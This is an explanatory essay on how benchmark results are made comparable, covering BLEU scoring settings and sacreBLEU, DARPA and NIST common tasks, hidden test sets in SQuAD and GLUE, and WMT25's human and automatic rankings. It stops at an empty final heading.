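# Hidden test sets, evaluation servers and human-judged shared tasks: how they keep benchmark results comparable, and whether they work in other fields

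## Why teams' results are hard to compare, and what a common task is

A common task is a research problem that many teams work on using shared training data and an agreed scoring method, with a referee who tests each team's system on data the team has not seen. American speech recognition researchers adopted this arrangement in the late 1980s. Machine translation and text search followed, and similar public rankings are now ordinary across AI. Common tasks address a problem that arises when teams test their own systems. Each team has to make many small decisions about how to run the test, and if two teams decide differently, their results cannot be compared directly, even if both worked honestly.

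### How a team measures its own system

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, and volunteers have labelled 10,000 messages. The program learns from 8,000 of them, the training set. The team tries several variants of the program on another 1,000, the development set, and keeps the one that does best. The last 1,000 form the test set, which the team doesn't use until the program is finished. Scores on the other two sets overstate how well the program works, because it may have memorised training messages and the team chose it for its success on the development messages. Researchers call any data left out of training held-out data, whether or not the team can look at it. A test set is hidden if somebody outside the team keeps the answers, and sometimes the questions too.

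A metric is the rule that turns the program's answers into a number. Here it could be the share of messages the program sorts correctly, so 940 right answers out of 1,000 would score 94%. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores.

The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a benchmark roughly as a competition in which teams may do anything with the training set and are ranked by their results on the test set. It adds that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test set away, but they put it on the internet instead. Much of the published record therefore consists of scores that teams computed themselves on test data they could see.

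A second team then reports 92% for its own spam filter. Readers can't tell from the two percentages whether its filter is worse, because the gap could have other causes. The second team may have drawn a harder 1,000 messages, or counted unclassified messages as errors where the first team dropped them. The first team may have trained its program five times and published the best run. Chance also plays a part, since a score of 94% on a test of 1,000 messages has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points.

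### BLEU, a score with hidden settings

Machine translation offers a case in which someone has measured the damage. Its dominant metric for many years, BLEU, counts how many word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation of the same text, the reference. For each length n from one to four words, let p_n be the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

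BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty on short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if the output has only c words against the reference's r. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and usually multiply the result by 100.

The formula does not define what counts as a word. Suppose the reference is "the well-known author died in Paris" and the output is "the well-known author died in Rome". If the scoring program treats "well-known" as one word, both sentences have six words, the four shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and BLEU is 76.0. If the program splits it into "well", a hyphen and "known", both sentences have eight units, the shares rise to 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU is 84.1. The translation is the same in both cases, and the score differs only because of tokenisation, the cutting of text into units.

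Over a full test set the effect is smaller, but it still matters. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of a single system from the 2017 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, in twelve language directions, changing only how the text was processed before scoring. The score moved by about 1.0 point on average and by 1.8 at most, which is often more than the gain reported for a new method. The largest shift was in German to English, where a widely used tokeniser gave 31.2 and the official WMT script gave 33.0. From English into Russian the official script gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3, so a reader cannot convert between the two by adding a constant. Ignoring capital letters raised the German–English score further, to 34.2, three points above the original 31.2.

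The number of reference translations also affects the score. For English to Finnish, the same output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two, because a second reference offers more sequences to match. The name of a test set can also be ambiguous. The English–German test of WMT 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and Post found that many researchers did not know this. He also checked seven well-cited papers and could not determine which scheme the researchers had used in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design on which today's language models are based. Such problems can arise without bad faith. Post admits that an early version of his own workflow processed the references, which altered his scores by half a point.

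His remedy was a small program, sacreBLEU. It takes the system's output as ordinary text, applies WMT's own tokenisation, and fetches the reference translations itself, so that the user never handles them. With the score it prints a signature, a line of abbreviated settings joined by plus signs. For the English–German test of 2014 the line begins:

`BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1`

The first entries mean, in order, that capital letters count, that the direction is English to German, and that there is one reference. The rest record the type of smoothing (a rule for sequence lengths with no matches), the test set and its version, the tokenisation (WMT's standard "13a" scheme), and the program's release number. Two scores with the same signature are comparable. Post took the idea from research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. Parsing researchers had been able to compare results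 for almost thirty years because they shared one scoring program and a settings file that specified details such as whether punctuation counts.

SacreBLEU standardizes how BLEU scores are computed, but each team still scores its own system. Because the team has the reference translations, it can score fifty variants of its system and publish only the best result. To prevent this, someone outside the team has to hold the test data.

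### From Pierce's complaint to the DARPA tests

The idea of having an outsider judge results came from a breakdown of trust between researchers and their funders. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, advised the US government that machine translation was a poor investment. The committee found that readers took longer to read machine output and understood less of it, and that correcting the output cost more than having a person translate from the start. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) cites a historian's judgement that the report nearly ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

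In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce criticised speech recognition research. He wrote that researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did little or failed for unclear reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. "The work," he wrote, "has been an experience, not an experiment." The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, funded one speech programme until the mid-1970s and then no more such work for about ten years.

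Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding around 1986 by putting evaluation at the centre of it. Kenneth Church recalls that evaluation "was not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. DARPA turned to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to act as referee. The laboratory became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. One of its engineers, David Pallett, had published a model procedure for testing speech recognisers in 1985, and the DARPA tests followed the structure of that procedure.

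The first round, in March 1987, still had loose controls. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes how the Bureau picked sets of 100 recorded sentences and sent them to two contractors, the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Both ran their recognisers on their own premises and counted the errors with their own software. The rules forbade them to tune a system by running it repeatedly on the test sentences, but allowed them to reuse the sentences to show the effects of different grammars or algorithms. Pallett conceded that so much reuse amounted to training on the test. Both contractors also had the full list of sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and some of the grammars they used had been fitted to that list.

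Scoring in that round had the same problem BLEU had thirty years later. A recogniser could identify a word correctly and still lose marks because its output didn't match the agreed word list. The list treated "SAN-DIEGO" as one word, but BBN's system output two, and CMU's system output "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes how the Bureau collected the contractors' scoring programs, wrote its own with the best features of each, and distributed it for the October 1987 round. The word list specified how each word had to appear in the output.

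A shared scoring program could still give inaccurate results. A researcher named Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser that left out 26.9% of the words, but the standard method of aligning output with the reference counted only 0.16% as left out. The difference was very small for good recognisers (1.58% against a true 1.66%), so the program was most accurate for the systems that mattered most.

Separating test data from training data took longer. For the June 1988 round, the Bureau used development material and saved its evaluation recordings for later rounds. Researchers then noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in a part of the corpus that teams might have used to train systems meant to work for any speaker. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

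### The three parts of a common task

A common task in its standard form has three parts. The first is a public set of training data, in which each example comes with the right answer. The second is a group of enrolled competitors, who each use those data to infer a rule for predicting the answers to new examples. The third is a scoring referee, who applies each rule to test data the competitors can't access and reports the score automatically. In the strictest version, competitors submit the program itself; in many others, they receive the test questions and send back answers. A common task is called a shared task when the organisers run it as a dated event, usually once a year, with one window for all submissions.

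In *Authors vs. Speakers* (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman compares a field before and after it adopted this arrangement, which he calls the "common task method". In 1962 Lawrence Kersta announced that people could identify a speaker from a "voiceprint", a picture of the sound, with more than 99% success. The phoneticians Ralph Vanderslice and Peter Ladefoged objected in 1967 that his subjects had chosen from a set they knew included the speaker, whereas a court needs to know whether two recordings come from the same person. Their own experiments had three subjects. Each side used its own test, and the dispute continued into the courts.

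NIST has run evaluations of automatic speaker recognition since 1996. It publishes a plan well in advance that sets the training data, the scoring rule and the format for results, and it withholds the test recordings. Thirty-six organisations entered the core test of 2006. The best system wrongly accepted about 2% of impostors at a setting where it wrongly rejected 5% of true speakers. The same round included trials in which a system learned a voice over the telephone and had to recognise it through a different microphone. Error rates were much higher in these trials, and a developer might well have left such a condition out of its own report.

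### What the method is for

Wayne's programme began as a safeguard against fraud, or against what Pierce had called "glamour" and "deceit". The withheld data and the neutral referee protect the funder from teams that deceive themselves as well as from teams that deceive others, and self-deception may be the more common problem. In 2011 the organisers of the PAN workshop set up a common evaluation for identifying who wrote a text, using e-mails from the bankrupt company Enron. Liberman thought the competitors had almost certainly kept the test messages out of their training. But the whole collection had been public for years, and researchers who had worked with it could have let those messages influence their choices without meaning to.

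Results are comparable if everyone uses the same test data and the same scoring code. Only that is required, and the data need not be secret, so sacreBLEU and the parsing researchers' program could make results comparable without a neutral party running the evaluation. A field whose only problem is that its results aren't comparable can therefore solve much of that problem with free software.

The faster exchange of methods depends on rules about how teams behave. Cieri and colleagues describe how each evaluation cycle in the DARPA programmes ended in a workshop, where teams had to explain what they had changed and how much each change had affected the score, so that everyone could copy what worked. John Prange, who helped to plan a government text-processing programme from 1989, borrowed the scheme from the speech researchers. In *Evaluation Driven Research* he lists open discussion of failures,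 as well as successes, among its components. Shared data also let in groups that could not have afforded to make their own. Soboroff, Awad and colleagues (2020) recall in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks* that before NIST's first Text Retrieval Conference in 1992, collections for search-engine research typically held fewer than 10,000 documents, and universities labelled them by hand and "jealously guarded" them. DARPA had asked NIST for a collection of half a million.

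Most of the testimony that common tasks speed up research comes from people who ran, funded or took part in them. The closest thing here to a comparison group is Liberman's contrast between research on identifying speakers and research on identifying authors. He argued that authorship research had fewer researchers, more scattered results and no record to beat because it had lacked a common task. But the two fields also differ in other ways. One of the PAN organisers replied that realistic texts for forensic work are hard to find, and that scarcity would have slowed authorship research however its results were evaluated.

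## Held-out, hidden and sequestered test data in SQuAD and GLUE

Benchmark organisers can stop teams from scoring themselves by withholding part of the test. SQuAD and GLUE, two well-known tests of language systems, differ in how much is withheld. SQuAD's organisers, at Stanford University, keep both the test questions and the answers private and run each team's program on them. GLUE's organisers release the questions, keep the answers private, and score the predictions that each team uploads.

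### Degrees of secrecy

In the least secretive arrangement, anyone can download the test questions and answers, and only rules limit how teams use them. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a set of tests for programs that learn from networks of linked items, has relied on such rules. OGB's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* set out how teams should use the test labels, and add that the organisers are working towards datasets with hidden test sets. A team that follows the rules and keeps the test answers out of its training data can still check its test score after every change to its system, without outsiders knowing how often it did so.

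If the organisers keep the answers private, a team has to submit its predictions to learn its score. The organisers can then count each team's attempts and score every team with the same program. But the team still has the questions, so it can read them, adapt its system to them, or answer them by hand. The organisers can't tell from a file of predictions whether a program or a person produced it. Some organisers, such as those of WMT, reduce this risk by releasing new questions for only a short time.

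The organisers never release a sequestered test set, so a team has to submit its system for them to run on the data. This prevents hand-labelling, because nobody on the team has seen the questions. A team can still learn something about the test set from each score it receives, so organisers also limit submissions.

| What a team could do | Public questions and answers | Public questions, private answers | Private questions and answers |
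|---|---|---|---|
| Compute its own test score | Yes | No | No |
| Train on the test answers | Yes | Only if they exist elsewhere | Only if they exist elsewhere |
| Pick the best of many variants by test score | Without limit | Within the submission limit | Within the submission limit |
| Adapt the system to the questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer the questions by hand | Yes | Yes | No |

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can check a public answer key, but only the organisers can check a private one.

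### A SQuAD submission from start to finish

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia and paid online workers to write questions about single paragraphs. The workers highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a continuous stretch of the paragraph. This produced 107,785 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers randomly assigned whole articles to training (80%), development (10%) or testing (10%), so no article supplied both training and test questions. SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, and a system has to recognise these and abstain.

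A team starts by downloading the training and development sets from Stanford's SQuAD site. It builds a system and saves the system's answers to the development questions in a file. The site also offers the script that the organisers use for official scoring, and the team can run it on that file:

`python evaluate-v2.0.py <path_to_dev-v2.0> <path_to_predictions>`

So far the team has only scored itself. To get an official result, it uploads its program to CodaLab, an online platform for running and documenting experiments. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, explain that a CodaLab job consists of a Docker image (a packaged copy of the software environment), the code and data it needs, and the command that starts it. The team first runs its job on the public development set. The organisers then rerun the job with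 the hidden test set in place of the development set, while CodaLab's access controls stop the team from reading the test file. The score then appears on the leaderboard.

CodaLab's documentation describes a small script that organisers can use to automate this step. The script finds runs with a submission tag, repeats each with the hidden data, and passes the predictions to the scoring program. Its sample settings allow each user five submissions in 24 hours. The leaderboard shows each participant's latest submission, even if an earlier one did better. This slightly reduces the benefit of repeated attempts, although a team can still stop after a lucky one.

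Running other people's programs takes a lot of work. Each system needs its own libraries and settings, and some consist of several programs that run in sequence. Occasionally a system works on the public data but fails on the hidden data. The organisers then have to send the team the error messages by hand, and these could reveal part of the test set. The advantage over collecting only files of predictions is that the organisers have working copies of the systems, which they can run on new test data years later to see whether they still score as well.

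The procedure can handle many entrants. In early 2017, 162 student teams from a Stanford course competed for four weeks on the hidden test set. The best student system would have ranked among the top three on the public leaderboard three months earlier.

### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD reports two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's output is identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It treats the output and the reference as unordered collections of words, or tokens. Precision P is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the output. Then

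F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The script compares the output with every reference answer, keeps the highest F1, and averages these values over all questions.

A handout for a Stanford course gives an example from the dataset, the question "Why was Tesla returned to Gospic?" According to the passage, he was sent back "under police guard for not having a residence permit", and the reference answer is "not having a residence permit". The official development and test sets contain three answers to each answerable question, each from a different worker. Suppose the second worker marked the same words as the first, and the third also included "for". After the script removes the article, the references have four, four and five tokens. Three possible outputs would score as follows.

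| Output | Exact match | F1 against "not having a residence permit" | F1 against "for not having a residence permit" | F1 that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not having a residence permit." | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| "under police guard for not having a residence permit" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "having a residence permit" | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The full stop in the first output makes no difference. The second output contains the right answer plus three extra words. Its eight tokens include all five in the longer reference, so precision is 5/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.77. The third output omits "not", which reverses the meaning, yet its F1 is higher than the second's. Both score zero on exact match. Everyone who uses the official script gets the same scores, but a wrong answer can still score higher than a correct answer with extra words.

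Human answers also lose marks over wording. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each test question as the "prediction" and scored it against the other workers' answers. These predictions matched exactly on 77.0% of the questions and had an average F1 of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which has an F1 of only 0.67. These figures are for version 1.0. The leaderboard for version 1.1 lists human performance as 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, so whether a system has beaten humans on SQuAD depends on the version.

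### A GLUE submission from start to finish

SQuAD tests one skill, while the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets to reward systems that cope with many kinds of task. The table shows each task's approximate test set size, whether its answers had always been private, and the score of the strongest baseline the organisers built. Where a task has two metrics, the score is their mean.

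| Task | What the system has to judge | Test examples | Answers always private? | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,000 | Yes | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 1,800 | No | 90.4 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 1,700 | No | 81.2 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same | 391,000 | Yes | 73.7 |
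| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 1,400 | No | 73.3 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither | 20,000 | Yes | 74.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 5,400 | No | 79.8 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3,000 | No | 58.9 |
| WNLI | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 146 | Yes | 65.1 |

A team downloads the data, runs its system on the test questions on its own machines, and uploads the predictions to GLUE's website. A grading script scores each task, and the leaderboard ranks systems by the plain average of the nine task scores:

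GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

The baseline's nine scores add up to about 630, which gives an average of 70.0.

All nine tasks count equally in the final average, whatever their size, so one WNLI example is worth about 0.08 points while one QQP example is worth practically nothing. On WNLI, none of the organisers' baselines did better than always giving the most common answer, which is right for 65.1% of the examples. Wang and colleagues therefore entered that constant answer in place of the systems' predictions, and many later teams did the same. It added 7.2 points to the average without requiring any understanding of pronouns.

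Only four of GLUE's nine tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) had privately held answers, which the organisers obtained from the datasets' creators. The answers for the other five had already been public in some form before GLUE existed, so a determined team might have found the answers for five ninths of the GLUE score. The organisers were open about this, but the leaderboard's overall score combines both kinds of task.

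GLUE's website limited each user to two submissions a day, or 730 a year, to discourage teams from fitting their systems to the private answers. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), its harder successor, kept the daily limit and added a cap of six a month, or 72 a year. SemEval, a regular series of shared tasks in language processing whose evaluation model GLUE followed, required organisers to allow only two submissions in each official evaluation phase, because participants saw their results at once and could otherwise tune to the test set (*CodaLab Frequently Asked Questions*). Google's Natural Questions, a sequestered question-answering test to which teams submit whole programs, also limits how often teams can make official attempts, which are separate from trial attempts that only check that a program runs (*User FAQ*).

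GLUE also has a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which does not count towards the average. The organisers wrote these by hand to test particular features of language, such as negation or quantifiers. In each example, a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. To check that the examples contained no accidental clues, Wang and colleagues trained two simple programs to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The programs were right 32.7% and 36.4% of the time, close to chance for three possible answers.

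The diagnostic set shows differences that do not appear in the average. Adding ELMo, a method that represents each word according to its context, raised one baseline's GLUE average from 63.9 to 66.4. On the diagnostic set, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the same change raised the score for double negation from 4 to 42 but lowered the overall score from 21 to 20. The organisers advise comparing systems within a category, but not comparing one category with another, because the mix of examples is somewhat arbitrary.

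### Three hard cases

WNLI has only 146 test examples, which a person could answer in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues put human accuracy on this task at about 96%. A team that submitted hand-made answers instead of the same answer for every example would therefore gain about 31 points on WNLI and 3.4 points on the GLUE average. The test set would still count as hidden because the official answers would be secret, but part of the score would measure the people who labelled it. QQP is much safer because labelling its test set would take more than a thousand hours at ten seconds per example.

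The SuperGLUE rules forbid teams to use the unlabelled test questions in developing a system, and forbid systems to share information between test examples. WNLI shows why the second rule matters. The organisers took a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and made a separate example for each noun that the pronoun could refer to. Only one of these nouns is correct, so a system that compares the examples has an easier task than one that judges each by itself. Sequestering the test data does not prevent such comparisons if the program receives the whole test file at once, as it does when the organisers substitute one file for another on CodaLab.

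A test's answers can also leak through the material used to build it. One SuperGLUE task, Word-in-Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The sentences come from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, which sort example sentences by meaning, so a team could find the answer by looking up both sentences. Wang and colleagues banned any use of the sense-annotated sentences from these sources, but the sources remain public. Such a test is effectively public and depends on the honesty of its users, even if the official answers are hidden on a server. GLUE's QNLI task has a similar weakness, since its examples are rearranged questions from SQuAD, and Stanford publishes the answers to SQuAD's training and development questions. SQuAD's own test set is safer in this respect because, although its paragraphs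 are on Wikipedia, workers wrote the questions and marked the answers specifically for the dataset.

The third case is a model that is too large or too secret to upload. SQuAD's procedure requires a team to hand over a working program, and a company may refuse to give a valuable model to a university. Size is the easier problem to solve. CloudCV's *EvalAI Documentation* (2025) describes a platform that accepts either predictions or code, and lets organisers connect their own computers if a test needs more power. But the organisers still need a copy of the model to run it themselves. If the owner won't provide one, they have to send the questions to the owner's computers, and the test set is no longer sequestered. The owner could save the questions, pay people to answer them, or train the next model on them. A contract can forbid this, but the organisers cannot easily enforce it, so they have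 to trust the owner, just as an owner who hands over a model has to trust them. GLUE avoided the difficulty because a team could take part without showing anyone its model.

### Whether the leaderboards are still in use

The SQuAD leaderboard appears to be dormant. In May 2024, Stanford's site still had instructions for submitting a model, but the newest leaderboard entries dated from 29 September 2023. The site's code was last changed on 13 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* (Letournel, 2026) announced that CodaLab's competition service had stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, but SQuAD uses a separate service, CodaLab Worksheets.

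GLUE and SuperGLUE are effectively retired. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on a benchmark-tracking website, dates this to late 2022, when the best systems had roughly reached the human baseline. It reports very few submissions since then and none from developers of the leading commercial models. Other servers have closed outright. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025, keep past results on display, and accept no new ones.

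A hidden test set is useful only while somebody runs the server. Once the server closes, researchers have to score themselves on the public development set, the practice the server was meant to replace. Organisers could release the answers when they close a server, which would make the test set an ordinary public one.

### What the server makes uniform

While a server is running, it tests every system with the same data, scoring code and metric. This removes the differences in tokenisation, test-set version and treatment of missing answers that made self-reported scores hard to compare. It does not equalise the work that went into each system beforehand. GLUE set no limits on a system's design, and SuperGLUE let teams train on any public or private data except a few banned sources. GLUE asked for some disclosure, and its leaderboard could display a short description of each system and its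 number of parameters. SuperGLUE required teams to name the datasets they had used.

The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard shows how much these unequal inputs can matter, because some teams entered the same kind of system twice. Judging by their names, the two entries in each row below differ mainly in one respect. An ensemble combines the answers of several trained models, so it needs several times the computation of a single model.

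| What differs | First entry | Exact match | Second entry | Exact match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | ALBERT, single model | 88.1 | ALBERT, ensemble | 89.7 | 1.6 |
| Tuning | Original BERT Large | 80.0 | Tuned BERT Large | 82.8 | 2.8 |
| Training data | BERT-Base with PMI-Masking | 80.9 | The same with additional data | 82.0 | 1.1 |

Only 0.3 points separate the top five entries on the same leaderboard. An extra round of tuning or a larger ensemble could easily have changed their order, so a team's rank is weak evidence that its method is better than that of the team below.

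## Human judgement as the score in WMT

SQuAD and GLUE could score systems automatically because people had written down the right answers beforehand. Nobody can do that for translation, since most sentences have many good translations. The German sentence "Der Arzt verschrieb ihr zwei Tabletten am Tag, aber sie nahm nur eine" could be translated as "The doctor prescribed her two tablets a day, but she took only one" or as "Her physician put her on two pills daily, though she only took one." Both are correct, yet they share only six of their thirteen words. A system that wrote "a week" instead of "a day" would match the first translation in twelve of thirteen words but get the dose wrong. BLEU and other metrics that count overlapping words would rate that mistranslation above the second, correct translation.

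WMT's main task, General Machine Translation, uses human judgement as its official score. The organisers collect new texts every year, give all teams the same short period to translate them, and have bilingual people rate the translations under written instructions.

### Three ways to score one sentence

Suppose a system translates the German sentence as "The doctor prescribed her two tablets a week, but she took only one of it." *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes three protocols a rater could use.

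Under Direct Assessment (DA), the rater reads the source and the translation and gives a single number. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks every error and labels its severity and category, and a formula converts the labels into penalty points. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which the rater marks each error as minor or major, without a category, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The table uses invented ratings and a common MQM weighting of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

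| Protocol | What the rater records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DA | One number | 70 from a rater who likes the style, 30 from one who notices the dose |
| MQM | "a week": major, mistranslation; "of it": minor, grammar | 5 + 1 = 6 penalty points |
| ESA | "a week": major; "of it": minor; then one number | 45 |

An ESA rater who has just marked the wrong dose as an error is less likely to give the sentence a score of 70. But the rater still decides how much the error matters, and raters differ on this. In MQM the penalties are fixed in advance, but the results can be odd, since six minor grammar mistakes would carry the same total penalty as the errors in this sentence.

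WMT first used ESA in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024). In 2025 it used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese.

### WMT25 from source text to ranking

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which teams could enter any of 30 language pairs, about half of which human raters scored. The organisers first collected texts that were unlikely to be in the systems' training data. For English, these were opinion pieces from February 2025, posts from the social network Mastodon from March and April, YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and an amateur story that appeared online in April. Each of the four domains came to about 9,000 words. For Japanese fiction, the organisers chose two stories because a digital archive had recently posted them, but the author had written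 them in 1938 and 1942.

The organisers then made the test harder for news, speech and social media, but had too little material to do so in the other domains. They used a program to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems would translate each document. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality, then removed garbled ones by hand. For the speech clips, the first step discarded 90% and the second about two thirds of the rest. Without this filtering, many strong systems would have scored too close together to rank. Because of it, the scores probably understate how well the same systems translate ordinary texts.

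Professional agencies translated the texts to provide references, and the organisers released the source texts to the teams. The release lasts only a short time. In 2026, according to the schedule that WMT (2026) published, teams received the texts on 18 June and had to return translations by 2 July. This makes it harder to translate by hand. The English texts of 2025 contained about 36,800 words, which would occupy one translator for about fifteen working days at 2,500 words a day. Teams also had to translate extra material from researchers who study particular problems, such as terminology or gender. It amounted to more than 72,000 segments across all language pairs. (A segment is one or more paragraphs, usually about 100 words long.)

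Teams uploaded their translations to a platform that checked the format and showed interim automatic rankings without team names, so that nobody could advertise a provisional first place. After the deadline, each team had a week to choose one primary submission. The 36 teams had made 96 submissions, but human raters considered only the primary ones, so a team could not enter several variants and report the one the raters liked best.

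The organisers added 24 systems of their own choice, including 20 large language models and three online translation services, which brought the total to 60. They gave all the language models the same instructions and used a script to collect the output. Sixty systems were too many for people to judge in every language, so an automatic ranking cut the field to about 18 per language pair.

The raters also saw only half of the test material. The organisers picked the segments on which the systems' translations differed most, because nearly identical translations give little evidence of which system is better. Raters worked in batches of about an hour, each with output from several systems. The organisers averaged each system's segment scores and compared systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one system consistently beats another on the same segments. They then grouped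 systems into clusters based on which differences were statistically significant.

Finally, the organisers published the source texts, references, submissions and human judgements, so anyone can recalculate the ranking or ask new raters to score the same translations. Once published, the test set is no longer hidden, and the organisers need new texts the next year. Because the texts, raters and competitors all change, a score of 85 in one year is not comparable with 85 in another, whereas scores on SQuAD's fixed test set could be compared over time.

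### AUTORANK and the two tracks

The organisers chose systems for human scoring with an automatic ranking called AUTORANK, which usually combined five scores. Two came from language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which the organisers prompted to rate translations as in ESA. The other three came from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, smaller models trained to imitate human ratings. MetricX and XCOMET also compare the output with a reference translation. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that these scores were reliable, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words.

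The five metrics have different scales, so the organisers first had to make them comparable. Let x be a system's average score on one metric. Then

z = (x − median) / (Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅)

where the median is that of all systems on the metric, Q₁₀₀ is the best score, and Q₂₅ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. (If the denominator is zero, the formula substitutes a tiny positive number.) The organisers average a system's z-values over all metrics to obtain z̄, and convert the result to a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst of N systems:

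AUTORANK = 1 + (N − 1) × (z̄_best − z̄) / (z̄_best − z̄_worst)

Here is an invented example with five systems and two metrics.

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | z₁ | z₂ | z̄ | AUTORANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| B | 88 | 74 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| C | 85 | 72 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| D | 80 | 68 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.42 | 1.79 |
| E | 20 | 60 | −6.50 | −1.67 | −4.08 | 5.00 |

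A simpler method, which sets the worst score on each metric to 0 and the best to 1, would put C ahead of A. System E scores so low on the first metric that A's five-point lead over C there would be worth only 0.07, while C's two-point lead on the second metric would be worth 0.14. AUTORANK keeps A ahead because it measures both leads against the spread of the better systems, which gives one broken system less influence on the order of the others.

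To choose the 18 systems for human rating, the organisers first took the eight best from the constrained track and then filled the remaining places from either track. A constrained system may have at most 20 billion parameters, and its developers must release its weights under an open licence so that other groups can build on it. Constrained systems compete only with one another. Unconstrained systems, which include commercial products like GPT-4.1, have no such limits and are compared with all entrants. The tracks therefore reduce the inequality in model size that complicates the SQuAD leaderboard, but neither restricts training data, so a team can still win because it has better data.

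Systems not selected for human evaluation kept their AUTORANK position as their official result. If the metrics underrated a system enough to exclude it, no human rater saw its output.

### What the human raters changed

The automatic and human rankings had different winners. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a constrained system based on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. It was still strong for its size, and reached the top group of the constrained track in ten language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and reached the top group in 14 pairs.

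Professional human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, compared with 7 of 11 in 2024. Results varied widely by language. The Icelandic human translation was alone in first place, 20 ESA points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Serbian one fell into the fourth group. Different sponsors had paid different agencies for the translations, so a low placing might be due to an agency's poor work as much as to good machine translation. The results also reduce the temptation to cheat by submitting human translations, since in most pairs an ordinary professional translation would not have reached the top group.

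These placings are one reason to score systems directly instead of by their similarity to a reference. When the reference is worse than the best machine translations, a system can lose marks for improving on it.

### How a system can win over an automatic judge

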